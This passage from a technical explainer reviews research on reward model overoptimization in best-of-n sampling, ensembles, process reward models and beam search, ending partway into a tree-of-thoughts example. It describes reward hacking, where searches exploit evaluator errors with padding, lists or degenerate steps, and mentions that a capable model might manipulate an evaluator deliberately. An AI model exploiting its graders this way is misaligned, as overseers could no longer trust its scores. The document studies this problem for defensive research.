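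Neither assumption has to hold for every possible answer. A search with 100 draws returns an answer from the top ten-thousandth of the ranking at most 1% of the time, by the np bound. If quality lies between 0 and 1, errors confined to that region can lower expected quality by at most about 0.01. The same evaluator may be harmful at 10,000 draws.

Developers can check the part of the evaluator's ranking that their search budget reaches. In a best-of-100 program, about 63% of winners come from the top 1% of answers. Developers could draw 10,000 answers to typical problems, rank them by evaluator score within each problem, and have people grade the top 1%. If the answers near the top are worse than those slightly below, a larger budget is likely to reduce true quality.

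## Experiments with a stand-in for true quality

People cannot judge every answer in a search with thousands of candidates, so researchers studying when true quality falls usually simulate human judges. They treat the scores of a large reward model, called the gold model, as true quality. The gold model picks the better answer in many pairs, and the researchers train a smaller proxy model on these choices as they would on human ones. A best-of-n search then selects answers by proxy score, and the researchers track the selected answers' gold scores as n grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design.

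Running a separate search for every n would be wasteful. Researchers instead generate one pool of N answers to each prompt and sort it by proxy score, lowest first. If a search draws n answers from the pool, the answer in position i wins when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of that is

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses this formula with 256 answers per prompt. In the worked example above, the highest and lowest scorers of the four candidates were wrong. For that pool, the formula gives a 50% chance of returning a correct answer at n = 1 and n = 2, 25% at n = 3 and zero at n = 4.

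### The original experiment

The gold model of Gao and colleagues had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and each learned from 90,000 of the gold model's choices. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score R followed the curve

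R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that differ between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and found that it predicted the new scores well.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (One of Gao and colleagues' captions gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by their formula it is the distance where the maximum occurs.) They plotted the constants without listing their values, so the table below uses invented values, with α = 1 and three values of β. The table shows the gain over a single draw, in standard deviations of the gold score.

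| Draws (n) | d | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.84 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Peak | | n ≈ 12 | n ≈ 1,400 | n ≈ 200 billion |

With β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Halving β doubles d at the peak and quadruples the KL divergence. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, reaching the new peak takes about 200 billion draws. A moderately better evaluator can therefore put the peak beyond any practical budget.

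The middle column also shows that the fall can be slow. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 loses about 7% of the gain, which researchers could easily miss in a small experiment. Stopping early also loses little, since 100 draws already give 94% of the highest gain.

The formula cannot hold at every budget, because it falls without limit as d grows, while the true quality of best-of-n levels off. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. They did not test this directly, but they note that normally distributed errors independent of quality could not have caused it.

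### Proxy size, data and generator size

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the fall, but its effect on the constants was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

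Gao and colleagues compared only two generators, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers before the search and gained less from it. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so it didn't exploit the proxy more than the smaller one did. This is less surprising for best-of-n, where nothing trains the generator to score well, than for reinforcement learning, where they found the same thing.

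For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It took a much larger KL divergence than with best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. This is consistent with the result above that best-of-n nearly matches the ideal solution of KL-regularized reward maximization, because real training doesn't reach that ideal. It can change the generator in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either score.

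When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to score each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the generator 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators often disagree. In searches of up to 12,500 draws, they found the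 fall in the gold model's score hard to observe without these wrong labels.

Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the proxies' scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five proxies score a sound answer 5, while four score a bad answer 3 and the fifth scores it 14. The mean ranks the bad answer higher, by 5.2 to 5. The minimum ranks the sound answer higher, by 5 to 3. The variance rule does too if the multiple is large enough, because the proxies' scores for the bad answer vary widely.

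With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single proxies' average when labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when labels were wrong. These percentages make the improvement look larger than it was, since a reward model's scale has no natural zero. With wrong labels, the gold model scored an ensemble's answer higher than a single proxy's about 58% of the time. The minimum and the variance rule kept the gold score from falling in both cases, but the mean did not when labels were wrong.

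Testing proxies on held-out comparisons did not show which were safe to search against. Coste and colleagues found that the proxy with the highest error on these comparisons was not overoptimized, while others with lower errors were. This fits the theoretical point that a small average error is weak evidence of accuracy on the answers a search selects.

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which researchers then fine-tune on preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied shared errors using human preference data. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with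 different pretraining picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the answers chosen by such an ensemble higher than the generator's ordinary answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. These searches used at most 64 draws.

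The evidence of shared errors comes from reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from the base distribution. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble gave longer summaries higher scores, so averaging the scores could not remove the bias.

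Such a bias could also affect best-of-n at small budgets. If a generator wrote lists 8% of the time, 32 draws would include at least one list 93% of the time, and an ensemble that scored lists highly enough would select one. This calculation is only an illustration, since Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure lists in their best-of-n searches.

Training several full models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a version that needs less, in which one network has three output layers that each give a score. During reinforcement learning, this design reduced the fall in the score given by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Because the three scores depend on almost entirely the same network, they seem especially likely to share errors.

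### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another remedy is to lower an answer's score when the answer is unfamiliar to the reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the numbers that a reward model computes internally when it processes an answer. They train this predictor only on typical answers from the generator, so its predictions tend to be accurate for those and poor for strange ones. The wrapper subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards learning systems for finding unfamiliar situations.

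Yu and colleagues counted an answer as good if its final result was correct, rather than scoring it with a gold model. Their generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, and their main reward model was OASST, the smallest that Huang and colleagues had tested. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any budget, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

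| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution reduced the fall in accuracy on all three tasks but did not eliminate it. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with caution improves steadily on GSM8K, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tasks, the search did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. Using the reward model's scores therefore lowered accuracy on those tasks, most of all on BigBench-Hard, where a search with 512 draws returned a wrong answer 98% of the time.

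The predictor has to learn the reward model's own internal numbers. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the output of a random network instead, GSM8K accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best caution setting in the same test. A more accurate predictor didn't necessarily help, because it could also predict well on strange answers and so fail to flag them.

Part of the gain may come from rejecting answers in the wrong format. The prompt required the final number in a set form, and in one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that caution rejected was both incorrect and in the wrong form. Caution may also reject excellent answers because they are unusual, which would be a problem for someone who draws thousands of candidates in the hope of finding one brilliant proof.

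### Whether the fall still appears

The fall still appears with recent reward models, at least small ones. Yu and colleagues also tested two models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. With both, GSM8K accuracy rose and then fell within 512 draws. The table compares these results with those of other studies.

| Study | Evaluator | Standard of true quality | Largest n | Fall under best-of-n |
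|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | 6-billion-parameter gold model | 60,000 | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | 44 million, correct labels | 7-billion-parameter gold model | 12,500 | Hard to observe |
| Coste and colleagues | 44 million, 25% wrong labels | Same gold model | 12,500 | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 billion and 7 billion | Correct answers on GSM8K | 8,192 | Still 12 to 13% above one draw |
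| Yu and colleagues | OASST, 1.4 billion | Correct answers on three tasks | 512 | Yes, on all three |
| Yu and colleagues | Skywork, 0.6 billion and 1 billion | Correct answers on GSM8K | 512 | Yes |

Accuracy falls in some GSM8K experiments but not in others, so the task alone does not determine the outcome. Drawing thousands of samples can still help with a larger evaluator, while a small evaluator lowers accuracy within hundreds of samples on the same kind of problem.

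*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an explanation for problems with a checkable answer. As n grows, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common among the highest scores. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect answers' scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer that scores 1.8 is then correct 69% of the time, but one that scores 5 is correct only about 12% of the time. Incorrect answers are in the majority above a score of about 3.5. Roughly one answer in 125 scores that high, so a search with ten draws would seldom find one, but a search with a thousand nearly always would.

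Accuracy falls in this example even though the scores are normally distributed, because the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones. The same paper derives a warning sign that uses only the evaluator's scores, so developers without an answer key could estimate the risk of drawing too many answers. Its theory concerns very large n, and how to tell from real data which pattern applies at a practical budget remains an open problem.

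Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their generator had 4 billion, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts.

They also proved a limit on the gold score in a simple model where answers' true scores are independent and normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of those scores, K is the KL limit and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain over the base distribution is at most

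σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

A set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the quality of any other answer, so no search can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), allowing more KL does not raise the limit. For best-of-n, KL grows like ln n, so the number of draws worth making rises at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

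The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a real reward model learns features that help it judge new answers. The experimental results nevertheless fit the predicted shape. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues took the highest gold gain at any tested budget. With the smallest type of proxy and correct labels, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this gain and one based on ln M accounted for 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Curves based on M or √M fit much worse. On either of the better-fitting curves, going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds no more to the gold score than going from 600 to 6,000.

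The trend persisted when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. It also held for the exponential form described above, which supports the view that best-of-n resembles ideal KL-regularized training more than training in practice. The law describes the height of the peak but does not predict how far the gold score falls afterwards.

### Limits of the gold-model design

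A gold model can itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues published the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The usual answer is a sponge.

| Draws (n) | Selected answer, shortened | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
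| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer, the sponge, after ten draws and later replaced it with worse ones. But the gold model scored the last answer, the pothole, above the sponge, so the pothole counted as the best of the four in the experiment. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

An experiment that treats a gold model's scores as the truth also leaves out errors in human judgment. In the earlier example of a reward model that favoured length, it could measure the reward model's poor generalization but not the raters' own preference for padded answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that real searches have an additional source of overoptimization wherever people's labels differ from what they want.

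Proxies trained on a gold model's labels may also make different mistakes from proxies trained on people's labels. Gao and colleagues used labels that always agreed with the gold model's ranking, whereas people are less consistent. Coste and colleagues reversed some labels at random, which adds disagreement but doesn't reproduce systematic human bias.

If the proxy and the gold model share an error, the search can exploit it without lowering the gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used two judges in reinforcement learning. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The other, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, detected more reward hacking. A falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking than a stable score is of its absence.

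Most of the generators in these studies have between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Gao and colleagues found little effect of generator size, but they compared only two sizes. They also note that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for one that was.

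## Tests of step-by-step search guided by process reward models

With a process reward model, a wrapper can drop a bad line of reasoning before the generator finishes it. But the evaluator also has many more chances to be wrong than in the gold-model experiments above, where it scored only finished answers. Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that this kind of search helps most at small budgets and often does worse than simpler methods at large ones.

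### Correct steps and promising steps

Lightman and colleagues' process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, while Snell and colleagues' model estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from that step. Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked a step as negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and positive if it was correct and made progress. They stopped labelling at the first negative step.

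Because labelling was expensive, the labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer. In a smaller experiment, in which a large reward model replaced the labellers, choosing solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. This method concentrates labels near the top of the evaluator's ranking, where errors do the most harm in a search.

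*Math-Shepherd* (2023) does without human labellers. It labels each step with the success rate of continuations from there, a method that Snell and colleagues later adopted. This rate estimates

v = P(correct final answer | the problem and the steps so far)

for the particular model that writes the continuations. Using the resulting scores to choose among answers raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K, and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

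An example in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) shows how the two kinds of label can differ. The problem asks for 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y, where x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The sampled solution starts with 3x = 153,770, which is 100 too low, and continues with 2y = 181,436, which is right. If continuations from the second step reuse the wrong value of 3x, their totals are wrong, so the correct second step gets a low label. If a continuation recalculates 3x correctly, it raises the label of the wrong first step.

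Success rates are also noisy. Snell and colleagues used 16 continuations per step. If the generator finishes correctly from a step 5% of the time, all 16 continuations fail 44% of the time, and the step then gets the same label as one from which the generator never succeeds.

The chance of success is arguably a better target for guiding a search than the correctness of each step, since a correct step may not help solve the problem. But someone who wants to rely on the reasoning, and not only on the final answer, needs to know whether each step is correct.

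### From step scores to a solution score

To compare whole solutions, the wrapper has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose one solution has 20 steps that each score 0.97 and another has three steps that each score 0.85. Multiplying the scores gives 0.54 for the long solution and 0.61 for the short one, so the short one ranks higher. If the wrapper uses the lowest step score instead, the long solution ranks higher, with 0.97 against 0.85.

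Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the step scores slightly penalizes long solutions. Using the minimum score instead made little difference in their tests, with 77.6% accuracy compared to 78.2% for the product. Snell and colleagues got their best results by using only the last step's score. They suspect this is because they trained on success rates rather than labels of right and wrong.

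One of their sample solutions supports this explanation. It correctly finds a point on a line equidistant from two other points. Its step scores start at 0.61, fall to 0.01, and climb back to 0.39 by the end. The product of all 11 scores is less than one trillionth, although no step is wrong. A low success rate in the middle of a solution may mean only that the generator seldom reaches the right answer from there, and once it has done so, the earlier estimates are out of date.

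### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search as algorithms

Step-level beam search keeps the best b of K partial solutions at each step and samples K/b continuations of each, so the total stays at K. With K = 64, the search generates 640 steps for a ten-step problem, about as much text as 64 complete answers.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every branch, so it needs a rule for choosing which one to explore in each round. A common rule is to move, at each point in the tree, to the next step with the highest value of

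Q + c·√(ln N / m)

where Q is the step's average score so far, m is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to the partial solution before it, and c sets how much the search favours less-visited steps.

Suppose a partial solution has had 20 visits and has two possible next steps. Step A averages 0.7 over 15 visits, and step B averages 0.6 over 5 visits. With c = 0.5, A's total is 0.92 and B's is 0.99, so the search tries B. If the new score is 0.2, B's average falls to 0.53 and its total to 0.89, and the search returns to A in the next round. Beam search with b = 1 would have deleted B as soon as A scored higher.

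Snell and colleagues tested a method between these two, called lookahead search. It works like beam search, but the generator writes up to k further steps after each candidate before the evaluator scores the result. They regard it as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration, and as largely representative of how such methods would work with a fixed evaluator. But lookahead search never returns to a branch it has dropped, so its results are only indirect evidence about full tree search.

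### How pruning errors compound

Suppose an evaluator has a 5% chance at each step of dropping every correct path. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one correct path survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten steps and about 36% after 20. In best-of-n, the evaluator also makes mistakes, but it chooses only once, after the generator has finished every answer.

Step-by-step search has an advantage that can outweigh this loss. Suppose a generator writes a correct step 80% of the time, so 11% of its ten-step answers are correct throughout. A wrapper that samples several candidates for each step will nearly always have a correct one to choose from, whereas best-of-n needs a complete answer with no mistakes. In the table below, the search keeps one candidate at each step and drops all the correct ones 5% of the time, and the best-of-n evaluator passes over the correct answers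 at the same rate. For each n, both methods generate the same amount of text.

| Candidates per step, or complete answers (n) | Step-by-step search | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 19% |
| 4 | 59% | 35% |
| 8 | 60% | 57% |
| 16 | 60% | 80% |
| 64 | 60% | 95% |

Checking each step helps at small budgets, where the generator's mistakes are the main problem. As the budget grows, a correct answer is almost always available, and the main source of failure becomes the evaluator's repeated choices.

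The model is very simple. A search that keeps several paths is less likely to lose all the correct ones. Errors may also occur together. If the evaluator failed on the same 5% of problems at every step, 95% of searches would keep a correct path. But real evaluators can make more mistakes when they have more candidates to score, which would hurt both methods.

### Early results with process reward models

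Lightman and colleagues tested their process reward model only with best-of-n. When choosing among 1,860 candidates per problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over an outcome reward model grew with the number of candidates. It picked a correct solution to one trigonometry problem even though the generator solved that problem only about once in 1,000 attempts. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, but the process reward model's did not.

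The reward model still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. There are ten ways for the bags to end up the same, because Bob can return either of the two balls of the colour Alice gave him. The selected solution counted only five, one for each colour, and the reward model accepted this plausible claim.

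Snell and colleagues used their process reward model to guide step-by-step search, with budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation. Its extra steps may have used up the budget, or the stronger search may have found more of the evaluator's errors. Snell and colleagues mention both explanations, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

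Snell and colleagues' results also depended on difficulty, which they measured by how often the generator solved a problem. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate with larger budgets, while best-of-n showed no sign of this. On moderately hard problems beam search consistently did better, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues think the evaluator is already mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly selects for irrelevant features that it rewards. Best-of-n used the same evaluator, so process rewards alone cannot explain the fall in accuracy, which appeared only when the search also used those rewards to prune.

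The searches sometimes found degenerate solutions. Some were only one or two steps long, and others ended with repeated steps with almost no content. In one example, the generator correctly converted 42 "baps" into 40 "daps" and then wrote "And we're done!" and similar sentences several times. The score stayed near 0.9, which is reasonable for an evaluator that predicts success, because empty remarks don't change whether the answer is right. But the score later fell to 0.64 on blank steps, so last-step scoring gave the correct answer less weight.

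Snell and colleagues recommend choosing the search rule according to each problem's difficulty. In their tests, this nearly matched or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers to each problem, eight times their largest search budget, and didn't count that computation.

### Where search falls behind repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter generators to compare step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which draws independent answers without an evaluator. They measured the any-sample success rate, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The beam search generated eight candidates at each step for every path it kept.

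They tested a process reward model and a value model, which predicts the final outcome from a partial solution. They describe the process reward model as scoring correctness, but they trained it on the Math-Shepherd data, whose labels come from continuations of partial solutions, so the two evaluators measure more similar things than you would expect from their names. The table shows the search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for one finished solution and for 32.

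| Problems | Value model, 1 | Value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search led in every row with one solution and trailed in every row with 32. Counting finished solutions also favours the search, because it generates about as much text to finish one solution as eight independent answers contain. With equal amounts of text, its lead at one solution would be smaller and its deficit at 32 larger.

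To find the cause, Yu and colleagues checked each selection stage of failed searches guided by the value model. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several continuations reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the failures, the value model discarded all the valid partial solutions at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid ones at some step. Selection failed most often when few of the candidates were valid.

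These figures may overstate how much the evaluator is at fault. On MATH, each stage had 64 candidates with 16 continuations each, or 1,024 attempts in all. If the generator succeeded 0.2% of the time from every candidate, the chance of at least one success would still be 87%. A single success would make the stage count as having a valid path, even though no candidate was more promising than the others.

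Yu and colleagues also tried choosing candidates at random, with a preference for high scores, instead of always keeping the eight with the highest scores. With the weakest preference they tried, the choice was almost uniform, assuming scores lie between 0 and 1, yet it raised the chance of keeping a valid path by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 points on Level 5 problems unlike the training data. One possible reason is that the highest-scoring candidates resemble each other and fail together. They measured this only at single selection stages and did not run complete searches with the new rule.

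The results of Yu and colleagues on hard problems differ from those of Snell and colleagues at least partly because the two groups measured success differently. Snell and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the wrapper returned the right answer. Independent samples may include a right answer to a hard problem that a learned evaluator fails to choose, so a high any-sample success rate doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The results of Yu and colleagues apply most directly when a reliable program, such as a proof checker, chooses the final answer.

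*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among the Chinese company DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts while developing a reasoning model. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected training against a learned step scorer to lead to reward hacking. For tree search, there are far more possible continuations in text than in chess, and they found it difficult to train a good value model to guide the search. Their objections mostly concern training, and they accepted that process reward models can help rank answers or guide a search.

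### Better step evaluators

The results depend on the evaluator, so a better one could move the point at which search stops helping. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator called ThinkPRM that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. For training data, they had a language model check solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, and kept 1,000 written checks in which every step verdict matched the human label. This used about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for a conventional process reward model built on the same base model.

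Beam search with a 3-billion-parameter generator was about 5 percentage points more accurate with ThinkPRM than with the conventional model. The test had only 100 problems, so the difference is about five problems. Neither model had trained on physics. On 86 physics questions, accuracy with the conventional model dropped substantially at best-of-32, and ThinkPRM did 8 points better. Averaging four written checks per solution added more than 5 points in beam search.

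Khalifa and colleagues got a better evaluator when they filtered the training data by individual steps. Keeping every check whose final verdict matched the correctness of the answer gave them almost twice as much data but a clearly worse evaluator. A check can reach the right verdict on a whole solution while misjudging the steps.

ThinkPRM has weaknesses that matter for search. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to rank candidates of similar quality. After it judges one step wrong, it is more likely to reject later steps, so its errors are not independent. It also typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, and beam search needs a check for every partial solution. The main beam-search comparisons went up to 16 beams, so they don't show whether ThinkPRM's advantage would last at the budgets where other evaluators fail.

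*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that the best search method depends heavily on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With a suitable method, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The losses at large budgets therefore make it risky to reuse a setting that worked with another generator or evaluator, but they are no reason to avoid step-by-step search altogether.

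Where possible, developers can also check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model is still a learned judge that a system can game. It proposes checking each step against a declared specification of the inputs and outputs for that kind of step. Such checks need no step labels, but they can miss a bad step that has the right form.

### When beam search provably improves

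*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, from September 2026, proves that a type of beam search improves with its budget. This search keeps the partial answers with the highest probability under the generator, rather than using a process reward model to prune. It estimates those probabilities by sampling N next tokens after each partial answer. A reward model scores only the finished answers.

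Let 1/C be the lowest probability that the generator gives to any token of the best answer, given the tokens before it. The paper constructs a case in which ordinary beam search loses the best answer at least half the time if N is at most C²/16. The reason is that a rare token can turn up by chance and look more probable than it is. A modified search ignores tokens that appear too seldom, and for a given answer length it needs N to grow only roughly in proportion to C. The amount by which its expected true reward falls short of the best answer's is at most

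(chance that the search loses the best answer) + ε₀ + 2√(D·ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the base distribution, ε₀ is its error on the best answer, and 1/D is the probability that the generator writes the whole best answer in one attempt. The chance of losing the best answer shrinks exponentially as N grows.

If the best answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, D is 1,024. Best-of-n would need on the order of a thousand complete answers to find it reliably, while beam search only has to find tokens that appear half the time. But the last term of the bound does not shrink with the budget. With ε² = 0.01, the value in the paper's simulations, that term is 6.4 in this example, while true reward cannot exceed 1. At that error level, the bound guarantees nothing when D is 25 or more.

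The proof also requires the best answer to be more probable than its rivals at every length. For every t, the average log-probability per token of its first t tokens must exceed that of any other sequence of t tokens by at least some κ > 0. Consider a rival that differs only in the last of those tokens. All the earlier terms cancel, which leaves

ln(probability of the best token / probability of the rival token) ≥ κt

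The best answer's next token must therefore always be the most probable one. With κ = 0.1, the hundredth token must be about 22,000 times as probable as any alternative. A program that could read the generator's probabilities would then find the best answer by greedy decoding, without any search. A program that could only draw samples could find it by taking the most frequent token at each position, given enough draws.

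The condition is much less plausible for hard problems, where the generator is often more likely to take a wrong approach than a right one. The paper proves that without this condition, beam search that keeps one path can lose the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many tokens it draws. The theorem's cut-off for rare tokens also depends on the probabilities of the best answer's tokens, which nobody knows in advance. A practical version instead sets the cut-off at a fraction of the most frequent token's share. It did well in simulations, especially when a single attempt succeeded only 1% of the time, but the theorem does not cover it.

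## Experiments in which the model judges its own candidates

A language model gives every text a probability, so the evaluator that takes the least computation is the generator's own probability for each candidate. Translation programs have long used this probability to guide beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested what happens when the search finds the translation with the highest probability.

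Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation becomes less probable as it grows. One search program used this fact to discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far, which guaranteed that it would find the most probable translation. The experiment used 2,169 English sentences and a model that translates into German. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

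| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 paths | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was no text at all. This can happen if a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.8 and gives a 2% probability to stopping at once. The whole translation has a probability of only 1.2%, which is less than that of the empty one. A single random draw would be empty 2% of the time, but best-of-100, choosing the most probable draw, would return the empty translation 87% of the time.

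A larger and more carefully tuned model still gave the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. Dividing the log probability by the translation's length corrected the bias towards short outputs, but exact search then did no better than beam search. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same problem in ordinary beam search, where quality peaked at 10 paths and then fell as translations became too short. The guarantee in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* does not cover this failure because it compares only answers of equal length, which rules out the empty translation.

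### Tree of thoughts on an arithmetic puzzle

Developers can instead ask the model for a verdict, as tree of thoughts does. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues ran the search as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes ways to combine two of the numbers, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
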